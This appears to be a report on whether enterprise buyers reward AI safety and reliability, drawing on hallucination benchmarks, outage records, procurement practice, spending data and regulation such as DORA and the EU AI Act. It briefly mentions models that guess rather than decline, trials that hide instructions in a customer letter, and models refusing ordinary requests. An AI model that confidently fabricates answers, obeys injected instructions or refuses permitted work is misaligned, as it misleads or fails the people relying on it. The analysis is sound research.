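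In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, the rates were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort. The effort setting affects the rate, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Carbon at only 4% on medium effort.

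A company can't use the hallucination rate as e in the checking model, although Voss treats a similar figure for Carbon, 4.2%, as a minimum error rate for business use. The company's questions will usually be easier than the test's, and its software may let the model look things up. Even on the test, the share of all answers that are wrong depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly.

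Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. This counts a wrong answer as doing as much harm as a right one does good. The table recalculates the score for errors that do three or ten times as much harm. The percentages of wrong answers, the accuracy of Opus and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 are estimates derived from the published figures. Fable's hallucination rate may be off by several points, and the other estimates by a point or two.

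| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Net score | If errors cost 3 times as much | If errors cost 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 48 | 14 | −105 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 54 | 43 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 28 |

Fable is far more likely than Argon to guess when it can't answer correctly, but it has the best net score because it gets so many more questions right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable and the two Google models are about equal. If it does ten times as much harm, Argon is clearly the best choice and both Claude models do more harm than good. A hospital and an advertising agency could therefore reasonably buy different models based on the same results.

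### Why models that guess still sell

Claude and GPT models sell very well despite these rates, partly because many of their customers can find errors easily. Programmers can run the code a model writes, and automatic tests catch many mistakes within seconds. In the checking model, c is then close to zero, so a wrong attempt does little harm and an AI that tries difficult problems is more useful than one that declines them. In October, Opus also scored slightly higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, 62 to 59.

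GPT-6.2 Sol roughly matched the older GPT-6 Astra on overall ability at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.25 a task in October, so the saving is roughly $5 a task, enough to pay for the human check in the example above.

Google's alternatives, Carbon and Argon, were also available only to selected users when Artificial Analysis published the October results. We therefore can't tell from sales up to then whether businesses would have preferred a model that guesses less.

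The best-known rankings give developers only a weak reason to reduce guessing. As Jackson and colleagues explain, most tests count correct answers and don't penalize wrong ones, so a model can only gain by guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) does penalize wrong answers, but its overall Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to factual accuracy and only 5% to avoiding hallucinations. If the index scores avoiding hallucinations as 100 minus the hallucination rate, a model that guessed 59% of the time instead of 4% would lose less than three points out of 100. GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked second overall.

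A low hallucination rate isn't enough to sell a model. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

Developers can reduce guessing considerably when they try. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the older set of questions, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Less than a year later, Argon reached 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Google's return to the top three developers partly to lower hallucination. Google evidently thought the improvement was worth making, though nobody outside the company can tell how much revenue it brought in.

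Customers may care more about a model's judgement than its recall of facts. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds GPT-6.2 Astra excellent at very hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. He reports that feedback has been mostly negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the new models needed to be nicer to work with and said upcoming releases would prioritize this. His response is modest evidence that complaints about reliability affect what developers work on, even when a model ranks near the top.

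### Outages

An unavailable model does no work, and customers notice immediately. In spring 2026, Claude's users had weeks of frequent outages and usage limits. Ramp also reported growing dissatisfaction with Claude's answers. Anthropic reset everyone's usage limits in April and signed a deal with SpaceX for more computing power.

Yet during April the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points in Ramp's data, enough to overtake OpenAI. The outages evidently didn't stop new customers from signing up. But Ramp's measure counts any business that pays Anthropic, so it would still include a company that moved half its work to OpenAI. As with CrowdStrike, growth might also have been faster without the failures.

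It is hard to work out how often Claude is down. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, which relies partly on user complaints, counted 17 incidents totalling just under 14 hours of downtime in the 12 months to 24 August 2026. That would mean Claude was available 99.84% of the time.

Claude's true record is probably worse than Outage.Report shows. NoCrash's *Is Claude / Anthropic down?*, which copies Anthropic's own incident reports, lists three incidents on 19 and 20 August that Outage.Report missed, lasting 107 minutes in total. But Anthropic reports an incident when more requests than usual are failing, though many others may still succeed, so adding up the length of its incidents would overstate the time when nobody could use Claude.

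The problems continued into the autumn. Anthropic's *Claude Status* shows errors on several models on 22 September. Fable and Mythos recovered within about 40 minutes, but Opus 5 was still failing then. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for other Claude models* (2026) lists incidents on 22, 23 and 24 October, one of them critical. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that errors affected five models at once on 25 October, from Mythos 5.1 to the small Haiku 5.5. Customers can't protect themselves against that kind of failure by switching between Claude models.

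Outages directly cost the developer some revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned about $7.7 million an hour, so 14 hours without any sales would cost it about $108 million, or 0.16% of a year's revenue. The actual loss would be smaller, because subscribers pay anyway and many customers send their requests later. Lost usage alone is therefore a fairly weak incentive to prevent outages.

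Contracts can strengthen a vendor's incentive to prevent outages. In a service-level agreement, a vendor promises a minimum level of availability and credits the customer if it falls short. Cloud companies commonly promise 99.9% availability each month, which allows about 44 minutes of downtime, and credit 10% of the month's bill if they miss it. Suppose a customer pays $50,000 a month and loses $10,000 for each hour without the model. A two-hour outage costs the customer $20,000, and the credit returns only $5,000. But without the agreement, the vendor would have lost only about $140 of usage, so the agreement makes the outage about 36 times as expensive for the vendor. How the contract counts partial failures also matters, since most of Claude's incidents seem to be partial.

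Businesses that need more protection can keep a second vendor on standby. If each vendor is available 99.5% of the time and their failures are unrelated, a customer with one vendor would be without a model for 44 hours a year, and a customer with two for about 13 minutes. Ramp considers the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools minimal, so many programmers could easily keep a backup. An outage then immediately sends the AI developer's paying work to a competitor, though the customer has less reason to cancel. The backup will be less dependable than the 13-minute figure suggests, because many of Claude's customers will turn to the same few rivals at once when Claude fails.

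## How companies choose AI vendors

A business that wants a safer or more reliable model still has to get it through its own purchasing process. Safety comes up at nearly every step, but companies use it more often to screen vendors than to choose among those that qualify.

### From questionnaire to contract

An insurance company that wants a model to draft letters about claims will probably look first at its existing suppliers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of executives at large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 65% preferred established suppliers when possible, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing.

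The insurer's security team then sends each vendor a questionnaire, which may have more than a hundred questions. The team wants to know where the vendor stores data, who can read it, whether the vendor trains models on it and how soon it reports a breach. The team marks most answers as pass or fail, so excellent answers mostly just get a vendor to the next stage. A bad answer can lose the sale before anyone tries the vendor's model.

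Next, lawyers read the terms. They check how long the vendor keeps data, what the customer may use the model for and who pays if something goes wrong. A safety measure can also get a vendor excluded at this stage. Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, for example, caused problems with regulated customers.

The insurer then tries the remaining models on old claims. Safety is most likely to win a sale at this step, because staff can see which model makes fewer mistakes and which refuses ordinary requests. They can also hide instructions in a customer's letter and see whether the model follows them. But they learn almost nothing about misuse prevention from a trial.

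Trials show less about reliability than they seem to. Suppose an insurer tests two models, one that makes a mistake in 2% of letters and another that does so in 4%. In a trial of 100 letters from each, it would expect two mistakes from the first and four from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The insurer would need about 1,100 letters from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

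Menlo Ventures' *2024* (2024), a report by another venture capital firm, lists the reasons companies' AI pilots failed. Implementation costs came first at 26%, followed by data privacy at 21%, disappointing returns at 18% and technical problems, especially hallucinations, at 15%.

By the time an insurer negotiates a contract, it usually has a preferred vendor. At this stage, safety comes up mainly in the promises the insurer wants in writing, such as notice before the vendor changes or retires a model. After signing, the insurer checks a sample of the letters the model writes, and the vendor can lose the account over a bad enough run of errors.

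Replacing an AI model is harder than switching between coding tools. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October VentureBeat survey of AI staff at companies with 100 or more employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working system. Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% found the change almost effortless. In 45% of cases, the company either had to rework its software after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

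If an insurer needs two engineers for four weeks to switch AI vendors, at $4,000 a week each, the switch costs $32,000. Switching to a slightly safer vendor pays only if the added safety is worth at least that much to the insurer.

### Why a minimum rewards less safety than a score

The questionnaire and the legal review set minimum standards, which affects how much safety a vendor has reason to provide. Suppose the insurer rates each model out of 100 for security and for the quality of its letters. It could require a security rating of at least 70 and then buy the model that writes the best letters. Or it could add the ratings together, counting security for 30% and quality for 70%.

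| Model | Security | Quality | With a minimum of 70 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | Passes, but loses to B | **84.5** |
| B | 75 | 84 | **Wins** | 81.3 |
| C | 60 | 90 | Excluded | 81.0 |

If the buyer sets a minimum security rating, C's vendor could win the sale by raising its rating by ten points, but A's 20-point lead over B in security doesn't help its vendor. If the buyer uses the weighted total instead, A wins.

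Real companies probably mix the two methods. Where they use minimums, vendors have a strong reason to meet them and little reason to exceed them. Buyers can then sincerely call security very important even though it rarely decides between the last two vendors, because both have already met the minimum.

### What buyers say they want

The most quoted evidence that safety helps sell AI comes from Menlo's 2024 report. When companies moved to a new language model, 46% cited "security and safety considerations", slightly more than cited price or performance. Menlo surveyed 600 US IT decision-makers at companies with at least 50 employees. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that safety attracts customers.

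Morning Consult, a polling company, asked similar questions in July 2026. Its report, *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), includes a sample of 500 managers at US companies with 5,000 or more employees.

| What respondents described | Security | Quality or performance | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for moving to a new model (Menlo Ventures, 2024) | 46%, including safety | 42% | 44% |
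| Factors "very important" in keeping or changing AI platforms (Morning Consult, 2026) | 75% | 78% | 52% |
| Major reasons for a change already made (Morning Consult, 2026) | 48% | 49% | 22% |

The last row is the most useful because it covers changes companies had actually made. It suggests that security matters about as much as quality and more than cost. The gaps in the 2024 survey are too small to rank the answers, since the margin of error would be about four points even if all 600 people answered.

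However, these answers are mostly about protecting the buyer. In the second row, Morning Consult's category was "security, privacy and data handling", and in the third it included data governance. Menlo combined security with safety, so a respondent who cared only about encryption would have given the same answer as one who worried about bioweapons.

The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the same Menlo survey, 44% cited price as a reason for changing models, but only 1% mentioned it as a concern when selecting AI applications. Menlo attributed Anthropic's growth that year to some companies switching when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available.

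Menlo's later reports emphasise capability. In a survey of 150 technical leaders, performance determined which vendor they chose, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025). Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) concludes that for now "money follows capability". Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for that report in September 2026, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* by the Chinese business journalist 岳 (2026).

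Wang and colleagues also found that capability drove Anthropic's gains, particularly in software development and data analysis. Their sample was 100 executives, at vice-president level or above, from companies with revenue of at least $500 million. An outside firm selected them, but not at random. Over a third of the companies, however, preferred models that run only on the developer's or a cloud company's servers over models that anyone can download, partly because of data security.

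Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, found in a survey that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Menlo, which invests in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of spending in 2025 and OpenAI 27%. Differences in which companies were counted may explain much of this gap, because Andreessen Horowitz left out AI coding start-ups, which buy a lot from Anthropic.

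Brand research gives mixed evidence on the commercial value of Anthropic's reputation. *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, a Morning Consult analysis by Pink, reports how strongly buyers connect a brand with a quality, where zero is roughly what the brand's size would predict. Anthropic scored +6 among business decision-makers for governance that can stand up to an audit. It scored −1 with business decision-makers and +1 with IT decision-makers for "Trustworthy AI", and −7 and −5 respectively for delivering measurable value. Pink gives no sample size or question wording, so small differences may mean little. If the scores are right, buyers see Anthropic as well governed but are less sure that it delivers measurable value.

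### What companies pay for

Ramp provides businesses with payment cards and software for paying bills. Its index (Ramp, 2026) uses payment records rather than opinions and covers more than 85,000 US companies. It counts a company as an Anthropic customer in any month when the company pays Anthropic anything through Ramp, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a $1 million bill.

In April 2025, about 32% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid OpenAI and under 8% paid Anthropic, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). A year later, Anthropic passed OpenAI, by 34.4% to 32.3%. Ramp then revised its method to capture more of what large companies spend, which raised both companies' figures.

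| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | Original |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | Original |
| April | about 38.5% | about 39.6% | Revised |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | Revised |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Revised |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | Revised |

The revised April figures, derived from the monthly changes in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, imply that OpenAI was still slightly ahead that month and that Anthropic overtook it in May. Anthropic's lead has grown since. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was a distant third in October at 6.3%, up 2.2 points in a month.

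Ramp's customers aren't typical American businesses, and Ramp (2025) accepted the criticism that they are more inclined to adopt AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's September figure for all AI vendors, 55.9%, with 19.8% in a representative government survey that ended in early May. The measures also differ, since Ramp looks for a payment during the month and the government asks about use in the previous two weeks.

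The index also misses many large buyers. OpenAI objected that its biggest customers don't pay by credit card, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*. Ramp also counts invoices, but only those that pass through its system. Large companies often buy models through a cloud provider instead, as Marshall (2026) points out in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. In that article's August survey, 33% of companies that named a main platform for AI agents chose OpenAI's, and 11% chose Anthropic's. Those respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical either.

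Most of Anthropic's new customers may not have rejected OpenAI. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Combined with the original April figures, this implies that about 23% of businesses paid both, 12% paid only Anthropic and 9% paid only OpenAI.

### Whether safety put Anthropic ahead

A VentureBeat article argues that Anthropic overtook OpenAI because its safety work made its models more predictable. The tools Anthropic uses to look for deception inside a model, for example, might also catch inconsistent behaviour. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a security company where 2,500 developers use Claude, said Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more than other LLMs".

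The argument is plausible for reliability, which may well be part of why a security company chooses a vendor. But Palo Alto Networks also developed features 20% to 30% faster with Claude, which would be a good reason to buy a model even if it had no reputation for safety. The article also doesn't compare how consistent the two companies' models were.

The timing of Anthropic's growth fits coding ability better than safety. Anthropic had advertised safety since 2021, yet fewer than one in 12 businesses on Ramp paid for its products in April 2025. Its share rose by ten percentage points between February and April 2026, just after it dropped its pledge to pause development. Many customers may not have known about the pledge, but it clearly wasn't essential to sales. Menlo's 2026 report identifies the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as the turning point for AI agents. Agent traffic on OpenRouter,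 a service that gives developers access to many models, tripled within a week of the release.

The spending records also point to coding. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Just 1% of businesses account for 80% of the money OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies.

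Low prices can't explain Anthropic's rise. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as more expensive than OpenAI's Codex and roughly as good. Yet in February, when the two companies competed for businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic won about 70% of the time. Ramp suggests that Claude had become "cool", helped by a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Safety may have contributed to that image, but so may the enthusiasm of the engineers who adopted Claude early.

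OpenAI had the wider range of products, including image generation and voice, so range doesn't explain it either. Range and existing contracts seem to matter more at the largest companies. In Morning Consult's survey, 73% of these companies had approved or used Microsoft Copilot, 44% ChatGPT Enterprise and 20% Claude.

Price did matter once the gap was large enough. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that, a month after release, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp blames the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's best model. The data retention rule probably put off some buyers too, so a safety measure may partly explain the slow start.

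Among businesses that track their token use with Ramp's software, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in the four weeks to October 23. A reputation for safety is unlikely to have changed enough in four weeks to explain this rise. New models, prices and a few large customers are more likely causes. The best argument that safety contributed is that it helped Anthropic pass security and legal reviews, after which its models' coding ability won the sale. Ramp's data can't show whether this happened, because they leave out vendors that a company considered and rejected.

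### Cheap Chinese models

American companies also buy from vendors that their own politicians call unsafe. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on US businesses that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

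The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that companies were adopting the models for their cost, customisation and performance, which was close to that of the best American models. It warned that the models' behaviour and security might differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. This kind of safety is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't readily judge its quality even after using the product, and the theory of credence goods predicts that they won't pay much for it.

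Anthropic's information sheet presents DoorDash as a customer that benefited from Claude's safety, but DoorDash evidently saw no contradiction in also using a Chinese model. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found a similar overlap among businesses using platforms that offer open models, including Chinese ones. In June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, and 93.2% of those also paid Anthropic. The median platform user spent $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for the median business that paid for AI.

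Open models handle much more work than their revenue suggests. Menlo estimates that they process 19% of the tokens US businesses use but receive only 4% of the spending. The average price explains the difference, at $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones:

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%.

Chinese models receive 89% of the spending on open models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi alone receives 61%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, receives 7%.

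These purchases don't prove that companies are indifferent to safety. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't need to send data to China, so the model may pass a security review more easily than an American service that keeps customers' logs. The chairs' warnings were mainly about national security, and most of that harm would fall on people other than the buyers. The companies had also adopted the models before the chairs' report appeared, so these purchases aren't evidence of how buyers respond to such warnings.

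Some buyers may not have considered the risk. In a September survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, 27% of those that answered could not confidently say which of their models were open-weight, according to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026).

### Putting a price on safety

A conjoint experiment could measure how much buyers would pay for safety, which the surveys and payment records don't show. Buyers would choose repeatedly between models that differ in safety, accuracy and price. Suppose an independent audit of misuse safeguards raises the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that buyers choose a model by 0.3, and each extra dollar per million tokens lowers them by 0.2. The audit would then be worth 0.3/0.2, or $1.50 per million tokens.

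A field experiment would be more convincing because the buyers would spend real money. For example, a cloud company that sells models from many developers could show safety ratings to a random half of its customers and compare what the two halves buy.

Published experiments of either kind on AI models for business are very rare, if any exist. The closest evidence comes from consumers. In a conjoint study published in 2022, König, Wurster and Siewert had more than 1,000 people in Germany choose between versions of an AI personal assistant. Participants valued an assistant that could explain its decisions, but a small extra cost cancelled out the appeal.

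## Assurance demanded by regulated industries and governments

Some buyers need evidence of safety, even if they wouldn't otherwise pay for it, because a regulator may ask them for it. A bank examiner who wants to know why a bank trusts an AI model will usually ask the bank, not the developer. The bank can't see inside the model, so it asks the developer for test results, audit reports and contract terms. Vendors that can't supply them lose the sale, even though the rule applies only to the bank.

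Compliance staff call this evidence "assurance". Its effect on safety depends on what each regulator asks about, and most ask about security and continuity before model behavior.

### A US bank

US bank regulators publish separate guidance on models and on outside suppliers. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced a 2011 version. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under it, a bank that buys a model should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its results with actual outcomes.

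That would be a demanding list for an AI developer, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. American Banker complained that this left bankers to sort out many of their AI concerns on their own. Bankers still can't ignore the risks, because examiners can act against unsafe or unsound practices.

The guidance on suppliers therefore matters more to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which dates from 2023, suggests that a bank look at a vendor's:

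- finances, experience and legal compliance
- security programme, including the results of staged attacks
- plans for recovering from a disruption, and its record in past ones
- procedures for reporting incidents
- audit reports and certificates, and whether they cover the service the bank will actually use.

The bank may also negotiate the right to audit the vendor and require it to fix problems, according to the law firm Hunton. If the vendor won't share information, the bank can look for other evidence, add its own controls or choose another vendor.

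This pressure may soon ease. In September 2026 the regulators proposed shorter guidance to avoid "check-the-box exercises". Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a bank could decide that a young vendor's other strengths make up for a short record or missing information. Banks would still be liable for what their vendors do on their behalf. The regulators are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). If they adopt the proposal, new AI vendors should find it easier to sell to banks, and established vendors' certificates will be worth less.

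Examiners are also getting more specific about AI. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. OCC (2026) notes that a simple agent with permission to start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare failures that could do serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements, but a bank that expects examiners to ask about these risks has a reason to ask its vendor about the AI's behaviour as well as encryption.

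### A financial firm in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. Unlike the American guidance, it is binding. A firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, and each contract must state where the supplier processes data, what level of service it promises and how the firm gets its data back if the supplier fails. The supplier must also help with incidents and cooperate with the firm's regulators.

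If the model supports a critical or important function, such as payments, the firm needs more from the vendor:

- precise performance targets
- rights to inspect and audit the vendor, including on its premises
- participation in security tests that imitate real attackers, where these are relevant
- a transition period long enough to move to another supplier.

A developer whose standard terms rule out inspections can't sign a contract that requires them. Firms may share an audit with the developer's other customers or use certificates, but they can't rely on certificates alone indefinitely for critical functions.

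European supervisors also directly oversee suppliers that they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. This probably makes it easier for a bank to buy a model through one of those cloud companies than directly from its developer. DORA is mostly about keeping services running and secure, so a model could meet every availability target and still give customers bad advice.

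### A hospital and a medical-device maker

Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, a hospital must have a business associate agreement with a vendor that handles its patient records. The vendor promises to protect the records, use them only as agreed, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. The government doesn't issue HIPAA certificates, and a vendor that won't sign the agreement can't have the data. In January 2025 the US health department proposed requiring vendors to also verify their safeguards in writing every year. Neither the agreement nor the proposed verification tests whether an AI model reads patients' notes correctly.

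Makers of medical devices usually need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if their software diagnoses or treats patients, and the FDA wants evidence that the product works for its intended use. A maker that builds on another company's model needs to know which version it is using, that version's known faults and when the model will change. Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must also list the software components. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated an international standard that requires makers to control their suppliers.

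Frequent new releases help a developer sell to programmers, but they are a problem for a company that builds the developer's model into a medical device. The device maker can agree with the FDA in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them, but it can't easily plan for the developer withdrawing the model. It may well prefer an older version with guaranteed support to a better one that could be withdrawn in a year.

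FDA authorization is expensive. In the fiscal year to September 2026, the standard fee was about $26,000 for the most common route and $579,000 for the most demanding one. Clinical testing can cost far more.

### What the certificates test

Buyers can't inspect every vendor themselves, so they ask for the same few certificates and approvals. SOC 2 and FedRAMP came into wide use as cloud computing spread. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

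| Evidence | What the assessor checks | Typical cost and time | What it says about a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether security controls worked over a period of months | Tens of thousands of dollars; often 6–12 months the first time | Almost nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has policies, risk assessments and internal audits for its AI | Tens of thousands of dollars or more; often 6–12 months | That the company has a process for assessing it |
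| FedRAMP, moderate level | 323 security controls on a cloud service | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars or more; a year or longer by the traditional route | Almost nothing |

Cost estimates are rough, and costs rise with company size. For FedRAMP, the US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. In 2025, FedRAMP opened a faster route that relies more on automated evidence, and it soon began giving priority on that route to AI assistants for government staff.

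ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a company's AI management system and not its models, though it is the standard that sounds most like a certificate of AI safety. A company could find that its model gives bad medical advice in 5% of cases, record the risk, make someone responsible for it, judge it acceptable and still pass. The standard doesn't require a pledge to pause development, and Anthropic, which obtained its certificate in January 2025, dropped its own pledge 13 months later.

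Most of these costs are fixed, so they favour large vendors. If approval costs $1 million, it takes half the revenue of a vendor that sells $2 million to the government, but only 0.5% of the revenue of one that sells $200 million. A small developer can avoid much of the expense by selling through a cloud company that already has approval. The cloud company then takes a share of the revenue and decides which models to offer, so it may gain more from the rules than any developer.

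### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating behaviour. It imposes its heaviest duties on uses of AI classed as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

Most of the duties fall on the company that puts the high-risk system on the market, often a deployer rather than the model's developer. That company must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep logs and technical documents, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

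A maker of recruitment software can't do all this without information from the developer of the underlying model, so the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. If the documentation is inadequate, those companies can now complain to the EU's AI Office through a dedicated channel, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. This gives a small software company some leverage over OpenAI or Google that it wouldn't have as a customer. It also lowers the risk, which Laufer and colleagues warned of, that developers will do less when a rule binds only deployers.

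The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. Raposo, a critic of the Act's burdens, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thinks they only give the EU more time.

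Some of the demand should arrive before the rules take effect. A company that signs a three-year contract in December 2026 will still be under contract when they do, so it has reason to ask for the documents at signing. But most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which also gives sellers a reason to launch early.

The Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance for certain systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). At the top of that range, a vendor selling one recruitment tool to 1,000 customers would spend about €40 per customer, while an employer that built its own tool would bear the whole cost. For most stand-alone uses, a company can assess its own compliance without an outside auditor.

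Separate rules cover general-purpose models, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office can inspect documents, evaluate a model, fine its developer or order the model off the market.

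A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Developers who follow its safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, set out in advance which risks they would find unacceptable, test for those risks, report the results to the AI Office and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Unlike following an official standard, following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. OpenAI has still publicly explained how its safety work matches the code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

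The code covers catastrophic risk, which hardly any buyer asks about, so the demand for assurance comes directly from the regulator. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $68 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter, that is about $2 billion. By the estimate given earlier, finishing a month sooner is worth between $80 million and $540 million in profit to such a company. The maximum fine would therefore deter it from skipping a month of required testing only if it put the chance of being fined at 4% or more, using the low profit figure, or 26% or more, using the high one. The AI Office has been able to impose these fines for only four months, so developers have little evidence for estimating that chance.

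### Selling to the US government

The US government is both a regulator and a very large customer, and it wants some safeguards much more than others. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that AI contracts must stop vendors from training their commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and must make it easier to change vendors. A companion memo required agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions, such as those affecting people's benefits or safety, and gave them a year to comply. These rules reward vendors for data security and reliability.

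In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under instructions the budget office issued in December, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and its limits, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

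An agency can test for truthfulness, which overlaps with reliability, but neutrality is harder to test because people disagree about which answers to political questions are neutral. A vendor can supply all the documents without settling that disagreement, so the rule may change vendors' documentation more than how their models behave. It could also lead developers to avoid political topics, because avoidance would be easier to defend than any particular answer.

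The government has also begun to object to some safeguards. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, a demand at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a contract clause that would let the government use AI for any lawful purpose. The clause would also bar AI systems from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies.

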